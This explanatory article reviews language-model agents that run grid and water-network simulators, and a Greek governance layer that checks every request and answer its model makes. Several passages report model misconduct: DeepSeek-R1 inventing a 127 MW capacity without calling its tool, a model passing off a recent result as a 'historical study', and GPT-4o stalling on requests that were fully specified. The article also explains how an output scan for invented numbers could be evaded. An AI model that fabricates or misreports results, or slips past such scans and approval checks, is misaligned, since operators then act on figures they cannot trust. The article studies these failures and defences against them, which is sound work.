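
Grid-Mind runs this test with and without the project, and by default rejects the project only if it causes a new failure. Suppose five outages each overload a line before the solar farm is connected. Grid-Mind rejects the solar farm if connecting it means a sixth outage also causes an overload, but passes it if only the same five do, even if one of those overloads rises from 115% to 130%. An optional setting also rejects projects that make an existing failure more than 2% worse. Shamseldein notes that grid operators differ on how much worsening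 they accept, so a utility would have to set its own threshold.

The limits draw on NERC's planning standards. *Standard TPL-001-4* counts the loss of a generator, a line, a transformer, a voltage-support device or one pole of a direct-current line as a single outage. The current version, *TPL-001-5.1*, also requires planners to study known maintenance outages under the loads they expect at the time. The 118-bus case has only one set of loads, so passing it is weak evidence that the grid would stay within limits on a hot afternoon with a transformer out for repair.

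Projects with inverters can go through two more checks. One tests transient stability, which is the ability of the grid's generators to keep turning in step after a sudden disturbance. The software simulates a short circuit of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the connection point and follows the grid for ten seconds. The project passes if the simulation runs to the end and no two generators finish more than a full turn (2π radians) apart.

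This is a weak criterion because a completed run does not establish stability. *AgentiGrid* (Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and notes that Grid-Mind reports no transient results. The system it presents, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, allows the angle between two generators to change by at most 180° and also checks whether voltages recover. An incomplete run is ambiguous too. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) explains that it may come from real instability, a numerical problem, a wrong parameter or a bad starting point.

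The other check compares the strength of the grid at the connection point with the size of the project:

SCR = short-circuit power at the bus / power of the inverter project

Grid-Mind requires a short-circuit ratio (SCR) of at least 3. At a bus with 1,200 MVA of short-circuit power, a 300 MW solar farm has a ratio of 4 and passes, while a 500 MW one has a ratio of 2.4 and fails. Grid-Mind estimates the short-circuit power from the equipment connected directly to the bus and assumes that the voltage at every neighboring bus stays constant. In a real short circuit, those voltages would also drop, so the estimate can be too high and Grid-Mind can pass a project at a weak point in the grid. Shamseldein describes the estimate as a screening value that a utility should replace with its own short-circuit study.

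A data center is a load, so it skips both of these checks. The AgentiGrid tests suggest this is a gap. Tsybina and colleagues added a 100 MW load to a 10,000-bus network, and the steady-state power flow was within limits. When they then simulated a short circuit at the same bus, the generators stayed in step, but 32 buses ended above the voltage limit of 1.10 per unit. The excess was tiny, under 0.0005, but a power flow alone would not have revealed it.

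### Searching for the largest acceptable project

A developer may also ask how much power a bus can take. Grid-Mind finds this limit with a binary search. It runs the assessment at the middle of a range, keeps the lower half if the project fails and the upper half if it passes, and repeats until the range is narrower than 1 MW. Starting from a range of 0 to 500 MW, this takes nine halvings (500 / 2⁹ = 0.98 MW).

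Grid-Mind's published limit for a load at bus 14 is 3.9 MW, which fits this sequence:

| Step | Load tested (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 250, 125, 62.5, 31.3, 15.6, 7.8 | all fail |
| 7 | 3.9 | passes |
| 8 | 5.9 | fails |
| 9 | 4.9 | fails |

If the search started from that range, 3.9 MW is the largest load that passed, and the simulated limit is between 3.9 and 4.9 MW.

The search assumes that if a project of one size fails, every larger one fails too, which isn't always true of generators. Suppose the voltage at a remote bus is too low, a generator of at least 20 MW would correct it, and anything above 30 MW would overload a line. The search rejects 250, 125, 62.5 and 31.3 MW because of the overload, then 15.6 MW because of the voltage. It then tries only smaller sizes and finds none acceptable, although 25 MW would have worked.

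Grid-Mind checks for contradictions, such as a larger project passing after a smaller one has failed, and switches to a coarse scan of the whole range if it finds one. But a binary search never tests a size larger than one it has already rejected, so the software would need extra test points to detect the problem in this example.

### 127 MW without a simulation

During development, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was asked how much load bus 14 could take. It answered about 127 MW without calling the capacity search tool, which it had access to. The search found a limit of 3.9 MW, so the model's answer was about 33 times too high.

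The measures described so far constrain the numbers that come out of the simulator, but they don't force the model to use it. A developer who trusted an answer given without running the simulator might buy land for a 100 MW data center next to a bus where, in the simulation, 5 MW already breaks a limit.

The 3.9 MW figure is correct for the simulated network but does not apply to a real substation in Ohio today. The 118-bus network represents part of the American Electric Power system in the Midwest as it was in December 1962. Christie, who typed in the data from a much-copied document, warns in *118 Bus Power Flow Test Case* (1993) that the line limits were not in the original and "are made up". According to PNNL's *A Real-Time Operations Manual for the IEEE 118 Bus Transmission Model* (2023), the network also lacks operating limits and other information that operators normally use.

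The capacity also depends on the chosen limits. Suppose the voltage at a bus is 0.952 per unit and each additional megawatt lowers it by 0.0005. The bus can take 4 MW if the minimum voltage is 0.95, but 24 MW if the minimum is 0.94. An answer to a developer should therefore state the network model and the limits along with the capacity.

### Three defenses against invented numbers

Shamseldein responded to the 127 MW error with three measures. The first is a prompt instruction never to state a specific value for a grid element unless the value came from a simulation in the current conversation or is a well-known standard. The prompt also addresses a problem with Grid-Mind's stored results. The model had sometimes cited a result from a few minutes before as a "historical study", making one simulation look like two independent ones. As with any instruction, the model may not comply.

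The second measure, forced routing, uses a short program to check each question before the language model receives it. If the question is about the capacity of a particular bus, or about which bus has the most capacity, the program starts the capacity search itself, so the model can't guess. But the program recognizes only these two kinds of question. It might miss "Would bus 14 cope if we doubled the factory?", and it doesn't cover questions about the lowest voltage after an outage.

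The third is a scan of the finished answer for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If the model called no analysis tool, the scan adds a warning to request a simulation but leaves the number in the answer. A model could probably avoid the scan by writing "roughly a hundred and thirty megawatts" or by putting the figure near a phrase the scan treats as safe, such as a reference to a NERC standard. One relevant tool call also turns off the scan for the entire answer, so a model could run a power flow and then invent a capacity.

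Tracing every number to its source, which a Greek system attempts, would close that last gap, but a model could still report a real result as the wrong quantity. In two AgentiGrid sessions, every number in the report was a real simulation result, but the model GLM-5.3 reported the lowest voltage anywhere in the network, 0.963, as the starting voltage of the bus under study, which was actually 1.096. The new load lowered that bus to 0.937, so the report gave a drop of 0.026 instead of 0.159.

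Shamseldein tested the last two defenses by asking DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 eight capacity questions each, with the defenses on and off. Both models always called the search tool and neither invented a number in either condition, so the experiment doesn't show that the defenses prevent invented numbers. With only eight questions, a model that invented one answer in ten would still make no errors 43% of the time. The test also used the scan itself to detect invented numbers, so it would have missed any that the scan misses.

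Forced routing cut DeepSeek-R1's average response time from 94 seconds to 28, since the program no longer had to wait for the model to choose the obvious tool. Even without evidence about its effect on invented numbers, the approach is sound for the questions it covers, and it takes almost no computation.

### When the system should ask first

The main benchmark measured whether Grid-Mind chose the right tool, or correctly chose none, in 50 scenarios. With DeepSeek-V3, it did so in 42 of them (84%).

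| Type of request | Scenarios | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Load, all details given | 8 | 62.5% |
| Generator or battery, all details given | 8 | 75% |
| One detail missing | 15 | 100% |
| Clarification over several turns | 6 | 83.3% |
| Follow-up question | 5 | 100% |
| Unusual or invalid request | 4 | 50% |
| Theory question | 4 | 100% |

Grid-Mind did better on incomplete requests than on complete ones because of a rule that Shamseldein added late in the project. In an earlier run, the system handled only 2 of the 15 incomplete requests correctly (13.3%). It tended to assume missing details, for instance that a project of unstated type was a load. A wrong assumption can reverse the answer, since a 50 MW load lowers the voltage at a bus and a 50 MW solar farm usually raises it. Under the new rule, a program checks for the bus, power and type before the model can act, and asks the user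 for whatever is missing. This raised the score on the 15 requests to 100%.

The same rule caused most of the mistakes on complete requests, because the system asked users to confirm details they had already given. In a small comparison, GPT-4o kept requesting confirmation on all eight fully specified loads and never ran an assessment. The rule is still worth having for connection decisions, because an unnecessary question takes an engineer a few seconds to answer, while a study of the wrong type of project may go unnoticed. But the system could be better at recognizing that "data center" already means a load.

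A scenario counts as a success if the model calls the right tool, whatever the tool returns, so none of these percentages measures how often approvals are correct. Shamseldein lists comparison with a utility's own reference studies as future work. Grid-Mind had only a placeholder for the link to PSS/E, a commercial simulator common at utilities, but *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies* (2026) describes agents that run the simulator.

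Newer models choose tools more reliably when the request is clear and the right tool exists. In the AgentiGrid tests, GPT-6 Luna and three other recent models issued exactly the requested commands in all 120 sessions. Without a suitable tool, they can fail completely. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) asked an earlier version of AgentiGrid to add a 50 MW load and run an N-1 test around it. With GPT-5.4, it used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens working out what a contingency was and never sent one to the simulator. Grid-Mind avoids this failure because one tool call runs the whole N-1 test.

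### Argonne's GridMind and the choice of outages

Argonne National Laboratory has a separate system with almost the same name, GridMind. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe one agent that calculates the cheapest way to run power plants within the grid's limits and another that studies outages. A user can raise the load at a bus and recalculate, but GridMind doesn't approve or reject connections. In an Argonne feature story, also titled *GridMind*, Kim says that all the system's numbers come from tested tools and that it supports operators without replacing them.

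Language models that use simulation tools can still report different results. Jin and colleagues had six models find the five most critical lines in the 118-bus network. Five models chose the same lines and reported a maximum overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini chose a slightly different set and reported 165%. Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have found stress the others missed, and say they had no reference answer to compare with. But the network is small enough that they could have produced one by simulating each line's outage separately and ranking the results.

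In another published run, GridMind reported a load of 4,242 MW and generation of 3,868 MW, which is impossible because generation has to cover the load plus losses. The software marked the case as solved, but the language model flagged the 374 MW gap and listed possible causes. The run counted 53 generators, while the paper's table lists 54, so the generation total probably left out the one that the simulator uses to balance the network.

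Simulating every case becomes impractical when two elements fail at once. The 186 lines and transformers of the 118-bus network form 17,205 pairs, so on a large grid an agent has to choose which to study. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose on a smaller network with 1,035 pairs, of which each agent could simulate 80. GPT-5.5 backed every outage in its reports with a simulation, but it found on average only 30% of the 20 worst pairs, so an engineer who read the reports would not have learned about most of them. A simple rule that picked the most heavily loaded lines found 52%.

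### The outage of August 10, 1996

Even if the language model always calls the simulator, asks for missing details and copies every number correctly, the simulation can still be wrong about the grid. Engineers in western North America discovered this in August 1996, when their network broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) compared recordings of the event with the region's standard planning model.

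Two major lines and an important transformer were already out of service that afternoon. At 15:42 a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and tripped. Five minutes later two more lines failed, and generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to shut down because of faulty protection equipment. Power started swinging between the northern and southern parts of the grid about once every four seconds. The swings stayed the same size for a while, then grew, until near the end each was about 60% larger than the one before. The lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the first McNary generator shut down.

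When the engineers put the same sequence of failures into the standard model, the swings died away. The simulated voltages did not decline as the real ones had, and the simulated frequency fell only 60% as far as the recorded frequency. Kosterev and colleagues found several effects that the model left out or simplified.

| Part of the grid | Standard model | August 10, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current link to California | Delivered constant power | Reached its control limits and joined the swings |
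| Automatic generation control | Absent | Raised output at three plants, which loaded strained lines further |
| Large steam plants | Responded quickly to falling frequency | Many did not, since boilers can take minutes |
| Hydro plants on the lower Columbia River | No slow voltage controls | Controls held back their voltage support |
| Customers' demand | Simple electrical loads | Many motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

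After the first four corrections, the simulated grid still damped the swings more than the real one had. The simulation reproduced the growing swings, at nearly the recorded speed, only after the engineers also changed the loads.

A language model connected to the standard grid model in 1996 would have reported stable, well-damped swings, exactly matching the simulation. Asking a second language model to check the answer, or rerunning the simulation, would have given the same result. Even with a corrected grid model, Grid-Mind's transient check might have missed the problem, because its default ten-second run covers only two or three swings of this kind.

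Because the recordings exposed the error, the western grid's coordinating council introduced performance tests for power plants and required updated models every five years, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). Engineers there also replay later disturbances in the simulator to see whether it reproduces them, as in a validation study from WECC, the council's present form. These checks also help with parameters that drift as equipment ages, a familiar problem in water networks.

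Language models are starting to work on the grid models themselves. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude models a faulty simulation of a solar plant and let them change four control settings until it passed eight quality tests. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten attempts. Opus typically reduced the settings from 10, 50, 10 and 50 to 1, 5, 1 and 5, and Sonnet to 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 3.5. Both sets pass the tests, but at most one can match the real plant. If the plant's controller still runs with the original values, an assessment based on either repaired model would approve settings the plant doesn't use, and only measuring the plant's actual response would show the difference.

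## Water networks: when the simulation no longer matches the pipes

A simulation of a water network can be accurate when engineers build it and become inaccurate later, as the buried pipes corrode and collect deposits. The western US grid model of 1996 had a different flaw, because it left out important effects.

Two research systems combine language models with EPANET, a free water network simulator from the US Environmental Protection Agency. In *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model helps control pumps and valves. In *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (Fasha, Al-Maayta and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes reports about leaks in Jordan.

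### What EPANET calculates

Engineers often give water pressure in meters, meaning the height of the water column it could hold up. Ten meters is about one bar, or 14 pounds per square inch (psi). Pressure plus ground elevation is called head, and water flows from higher head to lower.

An EPANET user enters the length, diameter and roughness of each pipe, the water levels in tanks and reservoirs, and the demand at each junction. As EPANET's *Analysis Algorithms* explains, the program then looks for flows and heads that satisfy two kinds of equation. The first applies to every junction and the second to every pipe:

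inflow − outflow = demand

head at start − head at end = r Qⁿ

Here Q is the flow, r depends on the pipe's length, diameter and roughness, and n is about 1.85 or 2, depending on the friction formula.

Suppose a district receives 50 liters per second (L/s) through two pipes from the same reservoir, one smooth and one rough. If EPANET starts with an estimate of 25 L/s in each, the rough pipe would lose more head than the smooth one. That is impossible, because both pipes connect the same two points. The program moves some flow to the smooth pipe, recalculates, and repeats until the two losses agree. In a city it does the same for thousands of pipes at once. The result depends on the roughness and demand that someone entered, and EPANET cannot check either against the real network.

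### WaterAdmin: demand levels from event descriptions

WaterAdmin's language model forecasts water demand. It reads a description of events in a building or neighborhood, such as a student gathering or a dining promotion, and assigns each of the next few hours a demand level from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). Wen and colleagues use levels because language models are poor at producing exact quantities.

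A small neural network receives these levels and the current state of the water network, then sets the pump speeds and valve positions. To train it, the software changed its parameters slightly in opposite directions, simulated both versions in EPANET, and moved the parameters toward the version that held pressure closer to the target with less energy. This division limits the language model's errors to choosing wrong levels, because it never sets a pump itself.

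The pipe network is Net3, a benchmark with 92 demand points. The only real measurements are of water use in two academic buildings, a residential area and a dining facility, which the team scaled up to cover all 92 points. GPT-4o wrote the event descriptions from the demand data and was told to describe how water use changed. The forecasting model therefore had to recover a demand level from text written to fit that level, which is much easier than forecasting from a real events calendar.

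The team measured energy use and how often the simulated pressure left its permitted range of 20 to 100 psi (14 to 70 m).

| Controller | Above maximum | Below minimum | Energy (MWh per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaterAdmin with six-hour forecasts | 7.6% | 15.0% | 0.85 |
| Neural network without forecasts | 19.6% | 17.7% | 2.96 |
| EPANET's built-in rules | 93.5% | 3.1% | 30.01 |

The size of the energy saving is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.34 for the same six-hour version. The forecasts also may not account for the whole improvement, because the team trained the six-hour version with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) 25 times as high as for the network without forecasts.

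Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 3 Flash made almost no difference, perhaps because five levels are too coarse for a better model to improve the results. No language model would help if the real pipes were rougher than the simulated ones, because the neural network learned its settings on the simulated pipes. The test used the same simulated pipes, so it could not reveal this problem.

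### A simulated leak in Amman

Jordan loses about half of the water it produces to leaks, theft and metering problems. Fasha and colleagues propose a system that would compare live sensor readings with predictions from an EPANET simulation, look up the utility's policies and eventually operate valves. So far they have built the simulation and the reporting.

The paper uses a hydraulic model with 1,164 junctions that represents a typical supply zone in Amman. It calls the model calibrated but describes no measurements behind it. The test used no sensor readings, only two EPANET simulations, one under normal conditions and one with a burst pipe. A Python program compared the two runs and located the burst by finding 15 pipes, clustered around it, whose flow had changed by more than 1 L/s. Llama 3.1 8B, running offline, then wrote a report that ranked the problems and recommended actions.

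Llama's report puts the leak at 30.1 L/s, a fifth of the zone's total demand. The paper's other results don't fit this figure. The escaping water must reach the burst through the pipes that meet there, but the largest increase in flow in any pipe was 2.3 L/s, and the pressure at the burst fell by only 0.03 m. According to EPANET's *The Network Model*, the program calculates a leak as a coefficient multiplied by a power of the pressure, normally its square root. Fasha and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.30. At the zone's average pressure of 40.2 m, that gives 0.30 × √40.2 = 1.9 L/s, if the coefficient uses the same units as the other flows. The simulated leak was therefore probably about 2 L/s. Llama presumably repeated 30.1 because its input contained that number, in which case the report matched the evidence Llama was given but overstated the leak by a factor of more than ten.

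Water in Amman typically arrives in cycles of 24 to 48 hours, so the pipes fill and drain. EPANET models every pipe as always full, and changing the roughness values cannot correct this more basic mismatch.

### A corroded pipe

The Hazen-Williams formula gives the head that water loses to friction in a pipe. In metric units it is

h = 10.67 L Q^1.852 / (C^1.852 d^4.87)

where h is the loss in meters, L the pipe's length and d its diameter in meters, Q the flow in cubic meters per second, and C a coefficient that is higher for smoother pipes. New cast iron has a C of 130 to 140, and EPANET's manual warns that roughness can change considerably with age.

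Suppose a cast-iron pipe 1,000 m long and 0.25 m across carries 0.05 m³/s (50 L/s) to a neighborhood. With C = 130, the pressure drops by 4.3 m along the pipe. If corrosion has cut C to 90, the drop is (130/90)^1.852 = 1.98 times as large, or 8.5 m. Suppose also that the pressure at the start of the pipe is 26 m, the ground is level and the utility wants at least 20 m everywhere, the minimum that Fasha and colleagues use. A simulation that still uses C = 130 gives a pressure of 21.7 m at the far end, but the actual pressure is 17.5 m.

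An operator asks whether the neighborhood will have enough pressure at the evening peak. The assistant runs the simulation and replies that the pressure will be 21.7 m, which is above the minimum. The assistant has reported the simulator's output correctly, but the figure is wrong because the simulation no longer matches the pipes.

A stronger language model would make fewer mistakes running the simulator but would give the same answer. In *Large Language Models for Water Distribution Systems Modeling and Decision-Making* (Goldshtein, Perelman and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote code that ran the simulator EPANET to answer questions in plain English. The models answered between 56% and 81% of 69 test questions correctly. Even a perfect score on such a test would only mean that the answers matched EPANET's calculations.

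### Why one pressure reading has several explanations

Engineers correct a simulation by calibrating it, which means adjusting uncertain values, such as roughness, until the simulated pressures are close to the measured ones. In the example, a gauge at the far end of the pipe would read 17.5 m, which would show that something is wrong but not the cause. The loss depends on Q divided by C, so a flow of 50 L/s with C = 90 loses as much as 72 L/s with C = 130. The pipe may be corroded, 22 L/s may be leaking out near the gauge, or a valve may be partly closed.

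Even if engineers rule out a leak and a valve problem, they don't know which part of the pipe has corroded. Two 500 m halves that both have a Hazen-Williams coefficient (C) of 90 lose about the same total pressure to friction as one half with C = 130 and the other with C = 72. A second gauge in the middle would distinguish these cases, but *Efficient Numerical Calibration of Water Delivery Network Using Short-Burst Hydrant Trials* (2024) reports that only 3–4% of the nodes in urban networks have pressure sensors.

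Van Gemert, Breschi and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor placement for real-life water distribution networks, ensuring observability under uncertainties*, calculated how many sensors the Dutch utility Brabant Water would need to work out every pressure and flow. The smallest of three networks, with 4,095 unknown values, needed 226 sensors, and the largest, with 132,893, needed 9,380. Van Gemert and colleagues add that installing hundreds or thousands of sensors is often not feasible.

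A close match to measured pressures is weak evidence that a model's pipe roughness values are right. *The elusive nature of roughness* (Dykiert, Stolarski and colleagues, 2026) describes a calibration in the Polish city of Wrocław, in an area with 1,341 pipes and 33 gauges, most of which were on hydrants for only two weeks. That was too few gauges to determine a roughness value for each pipe, so software grouped similar pipes and looked for one value per group. Seven ways of grouping the pipes, into 21 to 45 groups, fitted the measured pressures almost equally well, with typical errors of 0.32 to 0.33 m, but repeated runs did not always return the same roughness. In one district, the roughness values from three of the groupings differed from those of a careful manual calibration by 43% to 55% on average, mainly because of a few pipes.

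Wrong values are hardest to notice when little water is flowing. If the flow in the corroded pipe drops to 10 L/s at night, the pipe loses 0.43 m, but the simulation predicts 0.22 m. This 0.21 m gap is smaller than the typical error in Wrocław, so a simulation that fits the night readings could still be 4 m off at the evening peak. Dykiert and colleagues left out night data. Engineers can also open hydrants to raise the flow. This is the most reliable method, but it is slow and wastes water.

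Comparing day and night gauge readings can distinguish a leak from corrosion, because the two would look different at night. If 22 L/s were still escaping then, the gauge would read about 1.7 m below the prediction.

### Comparing predictions with fresh readings

Neither system has working software that checks the simulation against real readings. WaterAdmin's paper describes no such check, no recalibration, no ranges and no rule for withholding advice. The Jordanian design includes the comparison, but its link to SCADA does not exist yet. Fasha and colleagues suggest, as an example threshold, flagging a flow that differs from the prediction by 25%. Their simulated burst raised the flow by at most 10.5%, so that threshold alone would not have flagged it.

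Normal operation can provide better thresholds. *HydroJEV* (Mu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets most of its thresholds from 80 simulated fault-free runs, and 2.5% of the results in those runs exceed them. If its ten checks were independent, at least one would exceed its threshold in 22% of normal periods (1 − 0.975¹⁰), and an assistant that stopped advising each time would soon annoy its users. *OpenTwin* (2026), a design for mobile phone networks, avoids this by accumulating evidence over time and updating the twin only when the total passes a limit.

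A utility still has to work out whether a mismatch comes from the pipes, the gauge or the simulation. Mu and colleagues asked AI models to choose between a cyberattack, a physical fault, unusual but normal operation, a faulty sensor and "insufficient evidence". They define a physical fault as a real change that the simulation cannot account for. A corroded pipe fits that definition, so a utility might send a crew to look for a burst when it needed to update the pipe's roughness value in the simulation. The test could not show how often this would happen, because the same hydraulic model produced both the events and the predictions.

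Recalibrating too soon can hide a real problem. If software lowered C to 90 as soon as the gauge read 17.5 m, and the true cause was a leak of 22 L/s, the simulation would match the gauge again but the leak would continue. Engineers should check the gauge, the valves and the flow before recalibrating. Vrachimis, Timotheou and colleagues (2021) narrow the search for a leak by keeping only the locations that could explain readings taken at several times.

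### Giving a range or no answer

Until engineers find the cause of the mismatch, an assistant can give a range. *Real-time hydraulic interval state estimation for water transport networks* (Vrachimis, Eliades and Polycarpou, 2018) calculated upper and lower bounds for a network in Cyprus, allowing for 2% errors in the roughness coefficients and the flow meters. With a simulated leak of 20 m³ per hour, the pressure went outside the bounds only at night.

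The same margins around C = 130 and 50 L/s put the pressure at the end of the corroded pipe between 21.3 and 22.0 m. A reading of 17.5 m would show that an assumption was wrong. Without a gauge, the narrow range would give false confidence, because the true C is far below 130. If engineers know only that C lies between 90 and 140, the range is 17.5 to 22.2 m, and the assistant should reply that it cannot tell whether the pressure will stay above 20 m.

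Where there is a gauge, a program outside the language model can withhold advice when the simulation is too far off. Before the assistant answers a question about the neighborhood, the program compares the latest reading with the prediction for the same moment. With a limit of 1 m, the 4.2 m gap would block any forecast for that area. The assistant could still report the measured 17.5 m, point out that it is below the minimum, and ask someone to investigate. A limit of 0.3 m would block many answers even in a network calibrated as closely as Wrocław's, while a limit of 5 m would allow forecasts despite the corroded pipe.

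The comparison also has to use measurements taken under conditions like those in the question. At 3 a.m. the gap caused by the corroded pipe would be within the 1 m limit, so the assistant would give a wrong forecast for the evening. The program could instead store the gap from the last busy period and apply it to questions about the next one.

The Jordanian design would stop the agent from acting automatically when its confidence is low, and would require an operator to approve critical actions. Low confidence is a poor substitute for a measured mismatch between the simulation and the pipes, because a language model that receives only the simulated 21.7 m has no evidence that the figure is wrong. An operator who sees only that figure has no reason to refuse approval either.

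## A Greek transmission model: rules enforced outside the language model

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes a research system from Athens that doesn't let its language model write numbers. The model cites a result by a label such as F1, and ordinary software inserts the value, unit and time. Grid-Mind, by contrast, let its model write numbers and then scanned the finished answer for suspicious ones. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos tested their design on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid.

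The twin is small, with 35 buses, 46 lines and 20 loads. It uses measurements and forecasts from public sources, including Greece's grid operator, IPTO. The language model can reach the twin only through a program called the governance layer, which checks every request the model makes and every answer it writes.

### One request, step by step

Suppose an operator asks whether any line would have been overloaded if line 12 had failed at 14:00 yesterday. The line and the results in this example are invented, but the steps are those of the Greek system.

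The model must reply in JSON, and the layer accepts only a request to run a tool or a final answer. For this question the model should request the line-outage simulation for line 12 at 14:00. The layer reads the reply as data and never runs it as code. If it can't parse the reply, the operator gets a standard error message.

The layer then checks whether the tool is on a whitelist of nine. Two of them find and retrieve measurements, two read notifications, one describes the network, two run simulations and two start forecasts. Next, it checks the arguments against a schema, as Ontario Power Generation's system does, and rejects impossible times such as 25:00. It also skips any call it has already run for the same question.

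Three of the nine tools count as having side effects because they can change stored data or start other processes. The line-outage simulation is one of them, so the layer stops and shows the operator an approval prompt. Each prompt comes with an approval token, a single-use code that expires after five minutes. The token is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments, so a token for line 12 doesn't work for line 13. The operator has to confirm on the dashboard, and typing "approved" into the chat has no effect.

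None of the nine tools can open a breaker or change a generator's output. So far the approval step has applied only to simulations and forecasts, where a mistaken approval does little harm.

Once the operator approves, the twin runs the simulation. Software reduces the output to a short summary, such as the number of overloaded lines and the worst one, and labels each item. The model reads the summary and either requests another tool or writes its answer. The layer checks the answer, fills in the figures and logs every step. By default, the model gets five steps per question and must then answer from the results it has. The layer's checks add 12 to 16 milliseconds. With one user, a request takes about two seconds, roughly 90% of which is the language model's running time.

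### How the model cites a numbered fact

For the question about line 12, the summary might contain these items:

| Label | Meaning | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Line removed | line 12 | 14:00 |
| F1 | Lines above their limit | 1 | 14:00 |
| F2 | Highest loading (line 7) | 108% | 14:00 |

P labels stand for details of the request, and F labels stand for results. The model writes that if P1 fails, the number of lines above their limit is F1 and the highest loading is F2. The operator reads the same sentence with "line 12", "1" and "108%" in place of the labels. Below it, the layer adds a Results block that lists each cited fact's variable, value, unit and time, along with the tool call that produced it.

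If the model types "108%" itself, the layer withholds the whole answer and shows the plain summary instead, even though the figure is right. This rules out copying errors, such as the model writing 420 MVA when a simulation gives 480. The layer does the same if the model cites an F9 that doesn't exist.

The idea goes back at least to *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described basketball games using references to a table of statistics, and software then replaced the references with the values. More than 99% of the references pointed to the right entry, and people checked texts about 20% faster when they could see where each figure came from. Software that instead searched the table for values matching those in a finished text found the right entry only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because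 the same number appears in many places. Any check that only looks for a figure somewhere in the simulation output has the same weakness.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), a World Bank proposal, is more permissive. The model writes the number with a label for its source, and the software that displays the answer checks the number against that source. The software marks numbers that match and shows the others without the mark or with a warning. The check can also allow rounding, so that 6% is accepted for a growth rate of 5.7%. Rounding a power line's loading from 100.4% to 100% would hide an overload. The Greek layer inserts the value itself, so the model does not control the rounding.

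The layer also handles gaps in the data. It never turns a missing measurement into zero. If a simulation finds no solution, the layer reports the result as unavailable, where poorly written software might report no overloads. It blocks the answer if fewer than half of the expected values in a series are present. That threshold is low, because with 13 of 24 hourly values the operator would still receive a maximum for the day, with a note that the data are incomplete, and the missing hours could include the evening peak.

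### Four rules and 118 tasks

Mylonas and colleagues set four rules that must hold in every run:

- Only tools on the whitelist run.
- No run exceeds its step limit.
- No tool with side effects runs without the operator's approval.
- Every number in the Results block comes from the twin and its databases or from the checked request.

The test has 118 tasks. In 62 of them, an operator asks for something ordinary, such as a day's highest load. Another 12 need approval, 12 contain invalid requests, 10 ask about missing data, 8 involve a failed service and 14 are attacks. The main model was Mistral-Nemo 12B, a small downloadable model from 2024. It did every task five times, for 590 runs. In a separate comparison, four models did every task three times, for 1,416 runs. A test program played the operator and checked whether the rules were followed by using the system's log rather than the model's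 own account.

All four rules held in every run. Mistral-Nemo completed 93.7% of its 590 tasks. In the comparison with three larger models, it completed 94.1% and they completed between 89.8% and 92.4%. The group had written the prompt while working with Mistral-Nemo, which is probably why the smallest model did best. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7, which makes a model's replies more random, lowered the share of correct tool choices from 96.8% to 91.9%, but the rules still held.

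The main test had 32 clear failures and five answers that two of the researchers had to judge by hand. In 11 of the failures, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. In seven, it listed the tables it had searched instead of the names the question asked for. In five attacks, it refused or answered off topic. In three more, the operator wanted to simulate the loss of two lines and the model proposed only one. If the operator had approved that proposal, the system would have followed all four rules but answered a different question from the one the operator asked.

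### What 590 runs without a violation can prove

A clean record doesn't show that violations are impossible, but it does limit how common they can be. Suppose a rule holds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it holds in all n runs is pⁿ. Values of p that would make such a record less likely than 5% are implausible, so the lowest plausible value satisfies

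pⁿ = 0.05, or p = 0.05^(1/n)

For 590 runs this gives a bound of 99.49%, so the record is compatible with about one violation in 200 runs. For 1,416 runs the bound is 99.79%, or about one violation in 470 runs.

The formula treats every run as new evidence. But at temperature 0 a model usually gives the same reply to the same question, so the fifth repetition adds little to the first. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that when results within a group always agree, the group counts as a single observation. Counting each of the 118 tasks once lowers the bound to 97.5%, or one violation in 40. Mylonas and colleagues also generated the tasks from templates, and only 87 of the 118 request texts are distinct. Counting only the distinct texts lowers the bound to 96.6%.

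There is even less evidence for the approval rule. It applied to 75 runs, which gives a bound of 96.1%, but those runs came from just 15 tasks. If each task counts once, the bound is 82%. The paper counts runs for its bounds on the rules, but it resamples whole tasks when it compares success rates, the treatment that the statistics library *evalci* (2026) uses for repeated answers to one question. The paper says its bounds describe this fixed set of tasks, not live operation.

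Statistics may also be the wrong way to assess the rules, which are ordinary program code that either checks every request or leaves a path around the check. An attacker would look for that path rather than draw tasks at random. Reading the public code can reveal more than repeating the same tasks another thousand times. Mylonas and colleagues name a formal proof of the layer as a next step.

Switching off the checks one at a time gives better evidence that they had an effect. Without the argument check, 18 of 36 invalid requests went through. Without the whitelist, all nine requests for unlisted tools reached the software that runs them. Most of those tools didn't exist, so the group added a harmless hidden one, which ran only when the whitelist was off. Without the step limit, one run made 14 calls.

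### The same model without the layer

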